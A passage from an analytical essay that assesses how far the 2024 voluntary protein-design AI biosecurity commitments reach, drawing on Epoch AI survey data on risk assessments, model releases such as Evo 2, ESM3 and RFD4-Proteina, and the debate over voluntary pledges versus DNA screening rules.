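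A White House policy issued a week earlier will affect protein designers more directly. From October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which have to screen orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rule could lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. The policy will make something very like commitment 3 compulsory for federally funded laboratories, whether or not their leaders signed in 2024. Privately funded companies will still be free to buy from suppliers that do not screen.

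## How much of the field the signatures reach

Nobody has counted the people who were eligible to sign, so we don't know what share of the field the 186 signatories make up. We can still compare where they work with where biological AI models come from, and check how often developers do what the commitments describe.

### Where the models come from

In *AI and biosecurity*, an August 2024 article in Science, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues took 59 publications on biological AI models from a database by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, and looked up where each publication's authors worked. Four countries dominated, and 83% of the publications had an author in at least one of them.

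| Country | Publications with an author there | Signatories who work there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 19% | 9% |
| China | 14% | 3% |
| Germany | 14% | 5% |

The two American figures look almost identical, but one is a share of papers and the other a share of signatories. A paper by a team in Boston and Beijing counts once for the United States and once for China, whereas nearly every signatory counts for only one country. This raises every country's share of the papers. A group that publishes five models can also be counted five times among the papers, but its head can sign only once.

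Comparing ratios between countries avoids part of this problem. There were about four publications with an American author for each one with a Chinese author, but the list has more than 17 signatories in the United States for each one in China. To match the ratio of publications, it would need about 25 signatories in China instead of six. This estimate is rough because only eight of the 59 publications (14%) had a Chinese author. Britain and Germany also have fewer signatories than their publications would suggest, though the gap is smaller.

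The list covers the largest models better. Of the 20 models trained with the most computing power, 18 had an American author. But computing power is a poor guide to risk, as Curtis and others argued using the example of GEMME.

The near-absence of signatories from China probably matters more now. In a 2026 survey of models released since about September 2024, Epoch AI found that the United States and China together produced most of them, with the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland well behind. About 60% of the signatories are in those two countries, but almost all of those people are in the United States.

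The survey also found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented models, which fits a list of signatories made up mostly of academics. But companies were far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable. The list therefore looks more like the field as a whole than like the part that makes the best-known models.

Counting signatories also doesn't show how much developers build on each other's work. In the survey, 253 models were adaptations of an existing model. Of these, 58 started from ESM-2, a protein language model from the project that Alexander Rives began at Meta, and seven started from AlphaFold2, whose lead developer, John Jumper, had not signed by April 2025. One developer's choice of training data can therefore affect dozens of later models, including some by people who have never heard of the statement. The statement did not influence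 ESM-2, which came out earlier.

### How often developers document risks

The same survey is the best available evidence on practice. It was commissioned by Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund Curtis's fellowship. Epoch AI searched for papers that introduced AI models in biology and found about 34,000 candidates. It used language models to screen these and extract details from the papers that remained, building a database of 1,196 models. Staff reviewed the 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard, so they should have caught most false reports of safeguards, but probably not the safeguards that the language models overlooked.

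Only 2.5% of the models in the survey had a documented pre-release risk assessment, and 3.2% had any documented safeguard. Many of these were general-purpose language models. The survey included the most capable ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 95% of them had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models, or about 17. The general-purpose models also had 60% of the risk assessments, leaving about a dozen among all the other models.

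These percentages do not measure compliance with the commitments, because Epoch AI did not separate signatories' models from others and could count only what developers had written down. Commitment 5 does not require anyone to publish an evaluation.

Many of the models also pose little risk. Nearly half are for protein engineering or for designing small molecules such as drugs, and there is little need for a security review of a tool that helps an enzyme survive heat. Curtis and colleagues argued that evaluating every model would be "both impractical and unnecessary". The ideal figure is therefore well below 100%, but nobody has worked out what it should be.

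If only about a dozen specialised models have a documented assessment, as the survey suggests, signatories can account for at most that many. The 186 signatories, nearly all senior developers, have almost certainly released more models than that since September 2024. Unless the AI tools missed a great many assessments, most signatories' models came out without a published one.

A researcher could compare signatories with non-signatories properly by looking for the 186 names among each paper's senior authors in the database, then checking how often each group reported an assessment or safeguard. The models compared would have to be similar, because a famous laboratory is more likely both to sign a pledge and to have staff who can assess risks. The comparison would also need models from before March 2024, to see whether signatories had changed their behaviour or had always been more careful.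 Epoch AI removed the safeguard details from the public database but offers them on request to researchers with a legitimate interest.

Even then the numbers might be too small to show a difference. If signatories led 100 of the models and assessed them at the same rate as everyone else, about 1%, we would expect one assessment. Three could mean that signatories were three times as diligent, or it could be chance. Reading the papers on the few dozen riskiest models might tell us more than a comparison across all 1,196. Nobody appears to have published either kind of study.

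### What signatories have released

The Arc Institute, where signatory Patrick Hsu works, took precautions with its well-known model Evo 2. The developers left many viruses out of the training data, and Epoch AI names Evo 2 as one of the few specialised models whose developers examined the risks before release.

The other is the open version of ESM3 from EvolutionaryScale, Rives's company. Curtis and colleagues report that the developers removed sequences unique to viruses, along with material connected to the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly. They then compared the open model with an unfiltered version to see how the missing data affected performance. Only about six specialised models in the survey had filtered training data.

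The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found this kind of filtering effective, but not necessarily durable.

It is hard to credit the pledge with the data filtering in Evo 2 or ESM3. The Arc Institute had already left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for the first Evo, so Evo 2 continued an existing practice. The preprint on the first Evo dates from February 2024, a month before the statement. ESM3 came out three months after the statement, which could have influenced its developers, but they may well have planned the filtering earlier.

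On 21 October 2026, David Baker's institute released a more recent protein design model, RFD4-Proteina, developed with Nvidia. According to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026), the model's success rate on computational benchmarks is five to ten times higher than its predecessors', and it generates candidates five to ten times faster. Anyone can download the code and weights. Baker signed the commitments and is the paper's senior author, but students led the project and the paper has 60 authors, so other people did much of the work.

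It is unclear whether the model came with a risk assessment. UW Medicine does not mention one in its announcement. Colbert (2026), in *RFD4-Proteina Improves Computational Protein Design through Open Science and Collaboration*, describes the partners and the time that early users saved. *The Communal Brain Behind RFD4-Proteina* (Institute for Protein Design, 2026) explains that the developers filtered their training data, but they did so to stop the model from producing overly long helices. The project's website, *RFD4-Proteina* (Institute for Protein Design and Nvidia), has menu entries for benchmarks, laboratory tests and documentation, but none for safety or misuse.

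The developers may still have done an assessment that the publicity left out, since Nvidia's policy is to record the results of its risk evaluations in model cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. The card for an earlier model in the same line, *Proteina-Complexa*, has a section on safety and security. One answer there recommends further tests before anyone uses the designed proteins. That advice concerns whether a design works and has little to do with misuse.

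Commitment 5 is loosely worded, so Baker would not clearly have broken his promise even if there was no assessment. Still, RFD4-Proteina is a major new tool from the institute that organised the pledge. A short public note on its risks would have taken little work and given other laboratories something to copy.

### The workshop and the survey

The main follow-up event, the January 2025 workshop in Washington, brought in people from outside protein design. About 40 people attended in person, and roughly 80 others seem to have taken part remotely, judging by Rosetta Commons' account. The day began with a presentation of the statement. According to Rosetta Commons, only one of the four sessions was about how to carry out the commitments, and the others covered biosecurity threats, pandemic preparedness and regulation.

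Rivera and colleagues addressed the resulting recommendations to scientists, policy specialists and funders. They called for forums for regular contact, DNA screening that can handle AI-designed sequences, and a study of the risks and benefits of design tools. These priorities are sensible, but people other than the signatories would have to do most of the work.

None of the seven published questions from a late 2024 survey of the Rosetta community is about whether protein designers knew of the commitments. Curtis (one of the statement's drafters) and colleagues published only selected findings, so they may have asked about this and left it out.

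The survey's sample was small, with 48 to 54 answers to each question. The organisers displayed a QR code for the survey on the auditorium screen at a Rosetta conference in Denmark, then shared the survey on the consortium's Slack. About three-quarters of the responses came in during the conference, and most respondents were European. People who care about biosecurity, or are annoyed by it, were probably more likely to respond.

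Most respondents were at least moderately familiar with biosecurity and felt confident evaluating the risks of their own work. Roughly half had come across at least one article whose safety or security implications concerned them. Some had checked individual protein designs for risks such as toxicity or the potential to cause allergies. Respondents disagreed widely about whether safety ever justifies restricting access to a design tool. If the Rosetta community is this divided, signatories will interpret a promise to limit the release of risky systems differently.

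### Whether a voluntary pledge is enough

Bloomfield and colleagues called the statement a "crucial first step" but argued that voluntary risk assessment would not be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers often know little about biosecurity, and there is no standard way to evaluate a model. They pointed out that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary ethics to protect people in medical trials or to keep live Ebola virus secure.

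This criticism came from people who wanted the pledge to succeed. Two of the article's ten authors, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby, are on the list of supporters, and three others had co-written the first Evo paper. The ten even described the pledge as stronger than it is, writing that signatories had committed to evaluate models before release.

Mark Dybul, another supporter, similarly told Nature on the day of the launch that the initiative was a good start and that he would sign it, but that "we need government action and rules, and not just voluntary guidance". Both he and Inglesby later signed the June 2026 letter.

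Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a narrow law. A US federal agency would check certain models before release and could impose safety measures, whether or not the developer had public funding. The rules would at first cover models trained on very large amounts of biological data with, for example, more than 10^26 computing operations, and smaller models trained on especially sensitive data. The largest figure that Epoch AI reports for a biological model is about 10^24, a hundredth of that threshold. Even if Congress passed such a law, most signatories could carry on as before, guided only by the voluntary commitments, unless they used especially sensitive data.

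The organisers also looked to funders and publishers, and the Institute for Protein Design had invited science publishers to the 2023 summit. Curtis and colleagues later suggested that funders could favour applicants who build risk evaluations into their plans. A condition on grants or publication would reach people who never signed, including students and laboratories in countries with few signatories.

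So far there is little sign of the norm spreading for risk assessments, given how few Epoch AI found. It has spread further for DNA purchases, where the White House will make screening a condition of federal research money from October 2027. The organisers hoped funders would spread norms in this way, but the condition is also the kind of government rule that Dybul wanted.

The signatories wrote in *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* that the benefits of current protein design technology "far outweigh" the potential for harm. Baker has made a similar case for open software. When his institute released an earlier design model with its training code, he argued that letting researchers "from São Paulo to Nairobi" use the same code "multiplies the rate of discovery", according to the Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available*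 (2025).

Neither side expected the models available in 2024 to pose substantial risks. They disagreed more about timing. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted oversight in place before a dangerous model appeared, because the data and methods needed to build one might already exist. The Rosetta members who wrote to the US government wanted restrictions to be based on evidence, and Rosetta Commons noted that there was little evidence on the risks of computational research. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when somebody is collecting it, but with so few documented evaluations, little is being gathered. The signatories were also judging the benefits and risks of the technology as it stood in March 2024, and the tools have improved a lot since then.

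The organisers' strongest argument is for checks where DNA is made. The Institute for Protein Design advocates screening and logging all synthetic DNA everywhere. Checks by manufacturers have an advantage over a pledge by developers because they apply to every customer, whether or not the developer of the model they used signed anything.

Bloomfield and colleagues also strongly supported compulsory screening of DNA orders, but said it would not be enough. No country legally required it in August 2024, and they thought some risk would remain even if every country did. They also wanted checks on the most advanced models, which seems to me a sensible precaution, since neither check is perfect.

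Commitment 3 is weaker than universal screening. Someone who plans to cause harm is unlikely to sign a pledge about where to buy DNA, so the pledge can work only indirectly, by giving manufacturers a commercial reason to screen. The strength of that incentive depends on how much DNA the signatories' laboratories buy, and nobody has published that figure.
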